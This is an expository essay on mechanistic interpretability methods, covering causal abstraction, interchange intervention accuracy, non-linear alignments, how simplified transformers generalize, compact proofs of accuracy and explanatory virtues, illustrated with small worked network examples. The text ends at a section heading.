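An alignment assigns each variable in the account its own group of network units and a rule for translating their activations into a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this with a small hand-built network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when x₁ equals x₂, and exactly one is positive when the inputs differ, so the two units together represent the variable "x₁ and x₂ are the same", though neither does so alone.

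Given an alignment, there are two ways to find out what an intervention on the network does in the account's terms. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state. Or we can translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the account. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same answer:

τ(N(u, i)) = A(τ(u), ω(i)) for every input u and every allowed intervention i

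N and A are the network and the account, τ translates inputs and states, and ω translates interventions.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers can set a unit to any value, including values it would never take on its own. Interchange interventions mostly avoid such values by running the network on a base input and replacing the unit's value with the one it takes on a source input.

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the aligned units.
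2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those units with the recorded activations.
3. Do the same with the account, by working out the variable's value on the source and inserting it into the run on the base.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges on which the outputs agree:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ [N(base, units ← source) = A(base, variable ← source)]

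The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over n pairs of base and source. For a language network, the output is usually its most likely answer.

Two tiny networks illustrate what this measures. In both cases, the account first computes s = a + b and then adds c, and each network has one hidden unit aligned with s. In the "or" network, this unit holds "a or b", which is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1, and the network adds c to it. In the "b + c" network, the unit holds b + c, and the network adds a.

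In one pair of inputs, the base has a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 and the source has a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The account copies s = 2 from the source, adds c = 1 from the base, and gives 3. The "or" network copies 1 from the source, adds the same c, and gives 2. The "b + c" network also copies 1, but adds a = 0 from the base and gives 1. The eight possible inputs form 64 pairs of base and source.

| Network | Ordinary runs that agree | Interchanges that agree | Mean error | Largest error |
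|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a or b", then add c | 6 of 8 | 48 of 64 (75%) | 0.25 | 1 |
| b + c, then add a | 8 of 8 | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 0.75 | 2 |

For the "or" network, the account and the network differ only when a and b are both 1 in the source, which happens for a quarter of sources, and they then differ by 1. For the "b + c" network, let a′, b′ and c′ be the source's values. The account gives a′ + b′ + c and the network gives a + b′ + c′, so they agree when a′ − c′ = a − c. This difference is −1 for a quarter of inputs, 0 for half and 1 for a quarter, so the account and the network agree with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8.

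Matching outputs don't show matching mechanisms. The account of the "b + c" network gets every ordinary output right, so it would look like the better account if we compared only those outputs. But it describes its network less accurately than the other account does, because the "b + c" network never forms a + b. An account that first formed b + c and then added a would agree with this network on all 64 interchanges.

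A score also needs a baseline. Suppose a third network adds the three numbers correctly, but a researcher aligns s with a unit whose output no other unit uses. Overwriting this unit has no effect, so the network still gives a + b + c. The account's prediction matches this output whenever a′ + b′ equals a + b, which is again 24 of the 64 pairs. The 37.5 per cent for the "b + c" network is therefore no better than the score of a disconnected unit.

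One remedy is to count only the 40 interchanges where the account predicts a change in the output. The networks and the account stay the same, but the disconnected unit now scores 0, the "b + c" network 35 per cent and the "or" network 70 per cent.

### Approximate abstraction

Exact abstraction has no degrees, and the "or" network does not satisfy it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the definition to accounts that are slightly wrong. Its running example is a causal model of winds and sea temperatures measured at many points across the equatorial Pacific. A much smaller model has one variable for the wind and one for the sea, and one state of the sea variable corresponds to El Niño. This model only roughly predicts the effect of changes in the wind.

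To measure how roughly, they choose a distance d between states of the account, follow both routes for every input and allowed intervention, and take the largest gap:

error = max over u and i of d(τ(N(u, i)), A(τ(u), ω(i)))

The error is the smallest figure that any translation of the inputs gives. The account is an approximate abstraction to within α if its error is at most α, and an exact abstraction if its error is zero.

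This method can also show where an account goes wrong. If the hidden unit of the "or" network and s are both set to 2, the network and the account both output 2 + c, so the rest of the network uses the unit as the account describes. The error appears only when nobody intervenes and a and b are both 1, because the unit is then 1 while s is 2. The account is therefore right about how the network uses the unit but wrong about how the network computes it. An interchange tests both steps at once, so it can't show which one the account gets wrong.

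Beckers and colleagues also prove a result that bears on Norton's distinction between an inexact description and a description of a different system. If each variable in an approximate account has its own group of units, the account is always exactly true of some imaginary system with the same units but different equations. For the "or" network, that system is a network whose hidden unit holds a + b. One can therefore always promote an approximation of this kind to an idealization, however large its error.

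Many accounts combine an approximation with an abstraction, and the order affects the error. To get from a real gas to the ideal gas law, one can first pretend that the molecules undergo frictionless elastic collisions and then replace their individual energies with a temperature. When an exact summary comes first and is then simplified, the final error is no larger than the error of the simplification. When the details are simplified first, a small error in them can grow, because the summary may be sensitive to those details. For example, if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one the network outputs. In circuit tracing, researchers simplify first, replacing the MLPs with a transcoder before they draw the diagram, so the transcoder's reconstruction error does not determine how wrong the diagram is.

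### Worst cases, averages and weights

The worst-case error depends on a single case. If a and b were both 1 on only one input in a million, the account of the "or" network would still have a worst-case error of 1, but its average error would be one millionth. The average error is useful for predicting typical outputs, and the worst-case error for ruling out a particular output altogether. A sample of interchanges gives a fair estimate of the average but shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found. Guaranteeing that it is no worse requires an exhaustive check or a proof.

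Beckers and colleagues also consider the probability that an error reaches a chosen size, which is useful for people who don't mind small errors. With all 64 pairs equally likely, the "or" network is off by at least 1 on 25 per cent of interchanges and never by 2. The "b + c" network is off by at least 1 on 62.5 per cent and by 2 on 12.5 per cent.

An average error depends on what is averaged over. Beckers and colleagues first average over inputs but keep the worst intervention. Applied to interchanges, with the source as the intervention, this would put the error of the "or" network back at 1, since a source in which a and b are both 1 gives the wrong result on every base. One intervention on the account can also correspond to many on the detailed system, so they then weight the detailed interventions by how likely each one is. For example, somebody could bring a room to an average of 70°F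 by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A theory of room temperature would fail badly there, but this case gets little weight because heaters have fans and almost never do this. Interchange interventions similarly copy only activations that the network produces on actual inputs.

The distance itself carries weights too. In one version it is

d = √(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + w₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + …)

where the x's are the account's variables, and a researcher who doesn't care about a variable gives it a weight of zero. Suppose we run the "b + c" network normally and give weight only to the output. The error is zero. If we also give some weight to s, the account is wrong whenever b + c differs from a + b, which is on half of the inputs. Giving s no weight and allowing no interventions on it amounts to deciding that the mechanism does not matter.

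All these choices are judgements of relevance, like the choice of target behaviour in Strevens's procedure. Beckers and colleagues therefore leave the choice of distance measure open, and they point out that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, describes gases in equilibrium, so an exploding gas is not a counterexample to it. Still, as with the target behaviour, researchers should make these choices before they see the results.

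### Low error is not enough

An account can also have low error because it contains little information about the network. For example, an account might have one variable with only one possible value, "the network is in some state". Every state of the network translates into that value, and so does the result of every intervention, so the two routes always agree. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, this account has zero error for every network, even though it explains nothing.

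Requiring the account to give the network's actual outputs excludes this case but not all similar ones. A complete list of inputs and their outputs also has no error if the allowed interventions change only the inputs, since it has no inner variable that could be wrong. The error must therefore be interpreted alongside the account's variables, their possible values and the interventions used to test them. An account that distinguishes three values of s and is wrong a quarter of the time can be more useful than one that distinguishes none and has no error.

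### When a less accurate account explains more

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner hold that an approximate abstraction can be faithful enough to give a genuine explanation. The "or" network supports this view. When a is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the account explains that the network outputs 1 rather than 0 because a raises s to 1 and s raises the output, and the corresponding steps do happen in the network. But when a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the account can't explain why the network outputs 1 rather than 2, because it predicts 2. The average error is 0.25 whichever of these outputs we want to explain. So an approximate account can explain, but the size of the error isn't enough to show that it does. The errors also have to fall outside the cases that the explanation is meant to cover.

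Geiger and colleagues suggest that a less accurate explanation may sometimes be better, even when an exact one is available. Their example is a network that judges whether two things are the same. It is almost always right, but it treats one particular pair of different things as the same. The explanation "it checks whether they are the same" is therefore slightly wrong. Adding "except for this pair, which counts as the same" makes it exact.

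They tentatively offer three reasons for preferring the simple version. Perhaps the larger system around the network treats its answer on that pair as an error and tends to correct it, which would pull the network towards the simple computation. The simple version may also predict better in general, because simpler algorithms tend to. Finally, it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair as the same, which may help explain its wrong answer. The exact version doesn't allow this explanation, because it includes the exception in what the network is supposed to compute.

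Researchers can check the first two reasons by training the network further to see whether the exception disappears, and by trying the two versions on new inputs. The argument from misrepresentation is weaker, because calling the answer a mistake already assumes that the network's job is to detect sameness. None of the three reasons gives much support to the account of the "or" network. The exact alternative, "form a or b, then add c", is just as short, so saying that the network forms a + b is no simpler. That account would be preferable only if there were evidence that training was moving the network towards real addition.

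### Rotations and other alignments

So far each variable has had its own units, but trained networks often spread a variable over units that also carry other information. Suppose one unit's activation is s + c and another's is s − c. Half their sum is s and half their difference is c, so a researcher can convert the two activations into s and c, replace s with its value from the source, and convert back. This is a linear alignment because the conversions only add, subtract and multiply by constants.

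Geiger and other colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds such alignments by training. It adjusts a linear transformation until the network's outputs after interchanges match the account's, then tests the result on interchanges not used in training. They applied it to a network trained to compare the items within each of two pairs and decide whether both comparisons gave the same answer. They could not find groups of units that represented the two comparisons until they rotated a layer's activations.

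The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the conversion to be linear. Geiger and colleagues use an example to show how much an unrestricted conversion can change. A circuit for the same puzzle has a part, D₁, that records whether the first two items match, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use D₁. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four items. Applying one more logical operation to D₁ and D₂ recovers whether the last two items match. After this conversion, the circuit counts as one that makes the two comparisons and then combines them. But setting the first comparison to false now requires rewiring D₂ to ignore the first two items, so the intervention changes how the circuit computes its answer as well as a value inside it.

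### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes causal abstraction trivial. If the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, provided four other conditions hold. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different states at every layer. Every possible output must be reachable from some state of each layer. Finally, the network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.

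Roughly, the proof works because each input leaves a different state in a layer, so the state identifies the input. An unrestricted alignment can therefore map each state to the value that any variable in the algorithm should have on that input, and use this value as one of the layer's new coordinates. After an interchange, the alignment has to turn the new coordinates back into activations. It can use any unused state from which the rest of the network produces the output that the algorithm specifies. Such states never run out, because there are only countably many interchanges and uncountably many states that lead to each output. The alignment itself therefore performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

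This result does not apply to the "b + c" network, because its hidden layer carries only a and b + c. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore produce the same hidden state, although a + b is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and no alignment of that layer can recover a + b. Large language networks have far more capacity to keep inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual kind of language network, almost surely keep all inputs distinct before training, if rounding in computer arithmetic is ignored.

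They then tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear alignments. They trained networks with three layers of 16 units on the four-item puzzle, reaching more than 99 per cent accuracy. With linear alignments, agreement with the two-comparison algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear alignments, agreement was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex alignments also reached more than 80 per cent agreement on untrained networks with random weights.

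The results for language networks went beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues used four networks from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, and the same kind of task that the indirect-object circuit performs in GPT-2 small. Their account has a single inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave it to", or ABBA. This order determines which name the account outputs. Only the two larger networks learned the task, yet the non-linear alignments reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on randomly weighted networks of all four sizes. They also aligned the account with the two smaller networks after training, though less well.

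Learning an alignment sometimes fails. On the puzzle, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Agreement stayed at about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and never exceeded 55 per cent even on the 1.28 million examples used to train the alignment. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the alignment exceeded 99 per cent agreement on them. It was therefore probably too small to fit the larger set, and its failure there does not contradict the theorem.

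### Which alignments to allow

Researchers already knew that several accounts can fit the same network. Sutter and colleagues show that without limits on the alignment, even a perfect score is no evidence for any account. But a strict limit could miss information that the network stores in a complicated way. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't claim to have solved it. They advise using linear alignments when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing an alignment's accuracy against its complexity.

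The case for linear alignments is partly empirical. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear alignments followed the 410-million-weight network's progress on the task much more closely than the accuracy of non-linear alignments did. But linear alignments were sometimes more accurate than the network, so even they may themselves learn part of the task.

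A better test is whether the alignment works on new material. Sutter and colleagues had used separate sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. When they tested the non-linear alignment on different names, it failed on the network with random weights. On the trained 410-million-weight network it was still perfect, and the linear alignment did reasonably well. In the random network, the alignment had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas the trained network seems to contain something that applies to names in general.

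Geiger and colleagues base their reply on such generalization. They accept that under an unrestricted alignment every one of these networks implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the alignment shows how to control the network. But they argue that some true claims of this sort explain little. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs that nobody has tried, or after more training. If a child solves the four-item puzzle with shapes and faces by making two comparisons, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An alignment supports such predictions only if it still holds for new inputs without further adjustment, and a conversion unrelated to how the network works gives no reason to expect that it will.

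This seems the right response, though Geiger and colleagues understate the problem when they say that reversible neural networks could not even learn the necessary interventions. That was true mainly of the algorithm that copies the first item. The reversible networks learned the other alignments well enough to produce the perfect scores. Geiger and colleagues also leave open which alignments to allow, and they expect the answer to vary between tasks and kinds of system. In the meantime, a reported accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score of the same kind of alignment on an untrained copy of the network, and with the alignment's own score on inputs that share no names or other content with the training examples.

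### Partial accounts

A complaint from 2026 is that exact equivalence handles partial explanations badly. The induction-head account, for example, describes one way a network raises the score of a repeated token. Other parts of the network also affect that score, so the account does not match the network exactly. An all-or-nothing standard therefore rejects it along with completely false accounts.

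One can relax the standard by tolerating some error or by narrowing the account's range. For the "or" network, the account is approximate over all inputs and agrees with the network on 48 of 64 interchanges (75 per cent). If we exclude the inputs on which a and b are both 1, six inputs and 36 interchanges remain, and the account agrees on all of them. Both reports are correct, but the narrower one is more useful because it gives the conditions under which the account fails, which the percentage alone does not.

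A partial account can also meet the standard of exact equivalence while leaving much of the network unexplained. During an interchange, everything outside the aligned units runs as usual, so ignoring how those parts work doesn't lower an account's score. The account that Sutter and colleagues tested on the Pythia networks has one inner variable, for the order of the names. Even if a network contained such a variable and the account agreed with the network on every interchange, the account wouldn't explain how the network recognizes the order or retrieves the right name.

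## Weighing explanatory depth against accuracy

Two accounts of a network can be equally accurate and still differ in how much they explain, because one may still hold when the inputs change and the other may not. Philosophers describe this as a difference in explanatory depth. They define depth in several ways, and these definitions can rank the same accounts in opposite orders.

### Rival definitions of depth

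Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward argued in 2003 that an explanation is deeper when its generalization holds under a wider range of interventions on the thing explained. A gas law applied to a flask of argon is deeper if it still holds after a wider range of changes to that argon, regardless of how many other flasks it covers. By this definition, the virial series is deeper than the ideal gas law because it still gives the right volume after someone compresses the argon to 100 atmospheres.

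Strevens holds that an explanation gets deeper as it drops details that make no difference, until it is as general as it can be while staying accurate and cohesive. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski (2010) instead divide explanatory power into five dimensions: how well an explanation holds up when background conditions change, how precisely it specifies what it explains, how accurate its facts are, how well it fits with other knowledge, and how easily people can follow it.

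A small example shows how these can conflict. Suppose a network completes strings of brackets. Given "[(" it outputs ")", and given "[()" it outputs "]". It makes no mistakes while the brackets are nested up to three deep, but at the fourth level it sometimes closes the wrong one. Here are three accounts of it:

- Copy: it repeats the type of the last opening bracket.
- Match: it finds the last opening bracket that is still open, and closes that one.
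- Match with an exception: the same, plus a description of how the fourth level goes wrong.

All three accounts predict ")" after "[(". The copying account fails once that ")" is in the sequence, because the last opening bracket is still "(" although it is no longer open. Hitchcock and Woodward would therefore rank matching above copying, and matching with the exception highest, since it stays correct at deeper levels of nesting. Strevens would drop the exception from an explanation of why "[(" leads to ")", because the fourth level makes no difference to that output. The exception makes the account more accurate and extends its range, but also makes it less general in his sense and harder to follow. "It outputs some closing bracket" is shorter than any of the three and never wrong, but it is too imprecise to explain why the output is ")" rather than "]".

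The disagreement shrinks once we specify which changes the explanation must hold under. If nobody will give the network inputs with more than three levels, the exception adds nothing under either definition. If people will give it deeper inputs, its mistakes at the fourth level are part of the behaviour to be explained, and Strevens's procedure keeps the exception too.

### Simplified transformers on new inputs

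Researchers can test range on a network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 200,000 strings with twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They tested how well the networks predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening ones. The networks were always right on arrangements of brackets they had seen in training, nearly always right on new arrangements, and right about 75 per cent of the time on deeper nesting.

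Each network had two layers with one attention head each. The first head appeared to compute the nesting depth at every position. The second used the depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another list called a key for each position it can attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged.

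| Simplification of the second head | Familiar arrangements | New arrangements | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the few directions along which keys and queries vary most | Almost always the same prediction as the network, even with four directions | Clearly worse match | Clearly worse match |
| Replace each key and query with the nearest of a small set of averages | Good match | Worse match | Worse match |
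| Give all the attention to the best-matching position | Good match | Good match | Differs from the network, and is slightly more accurate at the task |

The first two simplifications underestimate how well the network handles new strings, and the third slightly overestimates it. Testing only on familiar strings would not have revealed these errors.

When the network goes wrong at moderate depths, it tends to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low, because its keys and queries strongly mark whether a depth is odd or even. A simplified version of the keys and queries with eight directions makes the same kind of mistake at these depths, so it seems to have kept the odd-even distinction and helps explain the network's errors. Beyond depth ten, however, its mistakes no longer resemble the network's, and it does badly at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeds.

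Friedman and colleagues found a more mixed result in larger networks trained on Java functions, where they simplified one head at a time. Agreement with the full network was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but not on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. They suggest that in real code the surrounding text also indicates which bracket comes next. The gap was widest where the network had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier word, and narrower for spaces and keywords. The drop was unusually large for one head, which seems to be an induction head. With only 16 of its 64 directions kept, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 per cent on Java and as low as 61 per cent on the other languages.

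In a third task, networks turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was no discernible gap on instructions that combined other words with a verb seen only on its own in training, but there was a small, consistent gap on longer sequences. So new inputs don't always expose a simplification. The experiments simplified only one part of a network at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger.

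### Knowing where an account stops working

The version with four directions resembles the ideal gas law at 100 atmospheres, because it fits well in one region and fails outside it. But a chemist can use the virial series to calculate the gas law's error from the density before doing the experiment. Friedman and colleagues had no comparable quantity for brackets, since a new arrangement can be just as long and deep as a familiar one, so they had to find the gaps by testing. Even the direction of the failure was hard to predict, since two simplifications did worse than the network and one did better.

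Knowing the range in advance would require knowing what the discarded directions do. Friedman and colleagues consider two ways these could matter. First, the method chose which directions to keep using a sample of 1,000 training strings, so new strings may use directions it discarded. A more varied sample would then help. Second, some feature may vary little from string to string but still be important to the output. A method that keeps the largest variations would tend to discard such a feature whatever the sample.

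The size of the discarded part of each key and query on a new input would be a rough counterpart to the density of a gas. If the second possibility is right, size alone is not enough, and a researcher has to work out how much the discarded part affects the answer. Running the full network measures this effect directly, but only for inputs that someone has tried.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about a network's internals generalize only as far as the causal evidence behind them. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. For a network that refuses harmful requests, the first kind, association, might be that some activation is usually high when the network refuses. The second, intervention, might be that raising the activation makes refusals more common on a set of prompts. Neither result establishes the third kind, a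 counterfactual, which would be that the network would have refused one particular prompt if the activation had been higher. The team examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

Their point about data is more directly relevant to range. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, the examples can't show which of the two a feature tracks, and an explanation based on only one may fail on inputs where they don't change together. Similarly, strings nested at most ten deep can't show which directions matter at depth eleven.

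Stronger causal evidence does not by itself show that an explanation holds for more kinds of input. Friedman and colleagues intervened on running networks and got nearly perfect results on familiar strings. This was the right kind of evidence, but at first it came from too few kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues also regard claims about single cases as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic here, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see what would have happened. Such claims are harder to verify when they describe the change in human terms, such as "if the network had recognized the request as harmful", because someone must then decide which activations that involves.

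### Turning an account into a proof

More tests cover more inputs but still leave some untested, while a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of 151 small transformers to prove how often each transformer was right. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible lists.

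The account is simple. The network's single attention head attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the list hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without going through the head. Turning this into a proof takes three steps:

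1. Write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number b.
2. Prove mathematically that, whatever the weights are, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy.
3. Run the program on the trained network. Its accuracy is then at least b.

The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the third step. The first step uses the account to find cases that the program may be able to treat together.

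The average figures illustrate the argument. Suppose the largest number m appears once and the other three are all m − 1. The head gives m 1/(1 + 3/3.44), or 53 per cent, of its attention and the others 47 per cent. Copying a number raises its score about 21.7 above the rest, so m's score exceeds that of m − 1 by about (0.53 − 0.47) × 21.7, or 1.5 using the unrounded shares. If the other three are m − 2, m's share is 80 per cent and the margin is 12.9. The direct path typically adds or subtracts about 2.5. This can't overturn the second margin, but a proof that uses only the size of the direct path's effect can't rule out that it overturns the first, even if it never does.

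| Proof | What it uses | Operations (roughly) | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The head and the direct path are separate, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on how large a number is | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations, because it establishes that a network which is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers must also be right on the lists in between. The sub-cubic proof is another sixteen times shorter, but the guarantee drops to 70 per cent of lists. The networks are as accurate as before, but this proof can't rule out mistakes on the other 30 per cent.

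A tight bound is evidence that the account behind it is faithful. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that describe attention by a single direction, from the smallest number to the largest. Networks that fitted this description better got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length, though even in the clearest case the fit explained only about two fifths of the variation. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because it may result from a clumsy proof rather than a poor account. For example, a better way of bounding a sum of two terms raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent at about the same proof length. The network's accuracy also limits the bound. If a network is wrong on half of its inputs, even a perfect account of it can't yield a bound above 50 per cent, so the team divides each bound by the true accuracy.

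### Why small errors accumulated

Researchers who ablate the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out usually replace them with an average value. A proof has to assume the worst value for each part, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. This difference matters when many small parts are unexplained. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 0.1 in magnitude, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 1.

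The team ran into this problem with attention. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, the main direction is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so describing the product by that direction alone is very accurate. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

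They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't line up. If so, an account can be nearly right about every part of a network and still not explain why the whole works so reliably. That reliability would depend on a great many small facts about the weights, and listing them all would bring back the long proof.

### Proofs after 2024

Later work applied compact proofs to harder tasks and then to language networks. Two teams had published conflicting accounts of the mechanisms in networks trained on the same algebraic task, and Wilson Wu and colleagues analysed the task again. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that they found a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length, which is how compact proofs should let researchers choose between rival accounts.

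People had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder that describes many layers at once with a single set of features. If εₗ is the bound on its error at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error at that layer. With K = 2 and t = 0.1 everywhere, the bound after ten layers is 102.3, a thousand times the error added at each layer. Unsurprisingly, the method gives no useful bound for a whole network. It does give one for a single MLP layer.

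Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same unit. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap, using a small network that writes children's stories. They then kept only the strongest feature at each unit and each word in the network's second layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63 per cent of the network performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 per cent without a penalty. A much stronger penalty halved the recovered performance, making the simpler description much less accurate.

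Another response, suggested by Gross and colleagues, is to estimate what unexplained parts typically do instead of what they do in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for wide, untrained networks. It estimates their average output from the weights, with less computation than sampling needs. Untrained networks are a favourable case because their weights are random. Training creates structure, and an estimate that ignores it may be wrong.

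Other researchers prove that the account matches the network, not that the network does well, but only for inputs near a given one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image networks and guarantee that circuit and network agree throughout a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for similar guarantees for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in language networks. For an autoencoder they want the smallest δ such that

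‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for every H in the region

where H is the network's internal state, SAE(H) is the reconstruction, and the left-hand side is the largest error in any single number. The region contains the states that arise when somebody replaces words with synonyms.

Replacing one word with a synonym in GPT-2's input changed about half of the autoencoder's twenty most active features, averaged over layers. Transcoder features were steadier, with nearly eighteen of twenty unchanged. In one example, a paraphrase turned features about growing a pathogen into features about workplace culture, which could mislead someone who screens requests by reading the features. But a change of features is not always a fault in the explanation, because a faithful explanation should change when the network does, and GPT-2 itself changed its predicted word on 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases.

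Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 for the worst case cut the proved error by about 90 per cent and the number of active features by 81 per cent, to about 14. The simpler description was therefore also more accurate in this respect. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove survival under a paraphrase for only two or three of the top twenty features. They also construct the region separately at each layer, because their method can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole network.

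### The virtues of an explanation

Compact proofs reward accounts for being accurate and short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set these two qualities within a longer list, which they draw from several philosophical traditions and call explanatory virtues. They define most of them by formulas, so that researchers can compare accounts on the same terms. If x is the data that an account E was made to fit,

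accuracy = P(x | E)

precision = the expected value of log P(x | E), if E is true

Accuracy is the probability that an account gives to what the network actually did. Precision is how certain the account's predictions are, whether or not they are right. Suppose a bracket network outputs ")" eight times and "]" twice. One account gives ")" a probability of 0.99 each time, and another gives it 0.6. The first is far more precise, at −0.08 bits per output compared with −0.97, where 0 means complete certainty. But the second is about 29 times as accurate, because the first gave each "]" a probability of only 0.01.

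Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate an account's success on single observations from its success in connecting them. For example, an account might give equal chances to the network always outputting ")" and always outputting "]". A single ")" then has a probability of 1/2, and so do ten in a row, which would have a probability of 1/1024 if the outputs were independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this gain in log probability, here 9 bits, co-explanation. They find that current work on circuits does badly on this virtue, because researchers mostly study each circuit separately, even when two circuits share parts. Fruitfulness is the probability an account gives to data collected after it was made. Friedman and colleagues' simplified heads were accurate on the strings used to make them but not very fruitful.

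Simplicity comes in three versions, which can disagree:

- Parsimony counts the things an account mentions.
- Conciseness is the length of its description in bits.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose one account names 10 features from a dictionary of ten million, and another names 20 from a dictionary of a thousand. The first is more parsimonious but less concise. Each feature takes about 23 bits to pick from the larger dictionary and about 10 from the smaller, so the first list needs about 233 bits and the second about 199. A table of a million sums, written out in full, is neither parsimonious nor concise, but it has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Complexity is the least strict of the three measures, but it is the hardest to use because no general method can find the shortest program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging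 sparse autoencoders by conciseness instead of parsimony gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, no small edit should improve

log(accuracy) − complexity

This puts both quantities on one scale. Suppose that describing an exception takes 20 bits, and that leaving it out lowers the account's log-accuracy by 10 bits for each exceptional output. The exception is then worth including if the data contain three such outputs, but not if they contain only one. This rule is sensible when data are scarce, but researchers can generate as many outputs from a network as they like. In a large enough sample, almost any recurring exception will improve log-accuracy by more bits than it takes to describe. The formula then favours the longer account, unless someone fixes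 the number of outputs to suit the account's purpose.

### Whether the virtues rank accounts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework for comparing accounts often doesn't determine which of two to prefer. It ranks one account above another that is worse in every respect. It also provides good reasons to reject the full record of a network's computation, which is accurate and precise but neither simple nor fruitful. In most real comparisons, though, each account is better in some respect, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow researchers to weigh the virtues according to their goals. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, but don't say how to weigh one against another. In their table, they grade methods, such as sparse autoencoders and compact proofs, rather than particular accounts.

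Bayes's rule cannot rank idealized accounts. It multiplies an account's accuracy by its prior probability to get the probability that the account is true, and an idealized account is known to be false, so its probability is zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include priors and define a virtue as a reliable sign of truth, but no virtue can raise that probability. The rule can compare only weaker claims that might be true, such as "attention on these inputs goes mostly to the last open bracket". Used this way, their list of virtues is still valuable, because it shows what a researcher gave up to get a simpler account and makes it harder to report only the flattering scores.

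### When the less accurate account explains better

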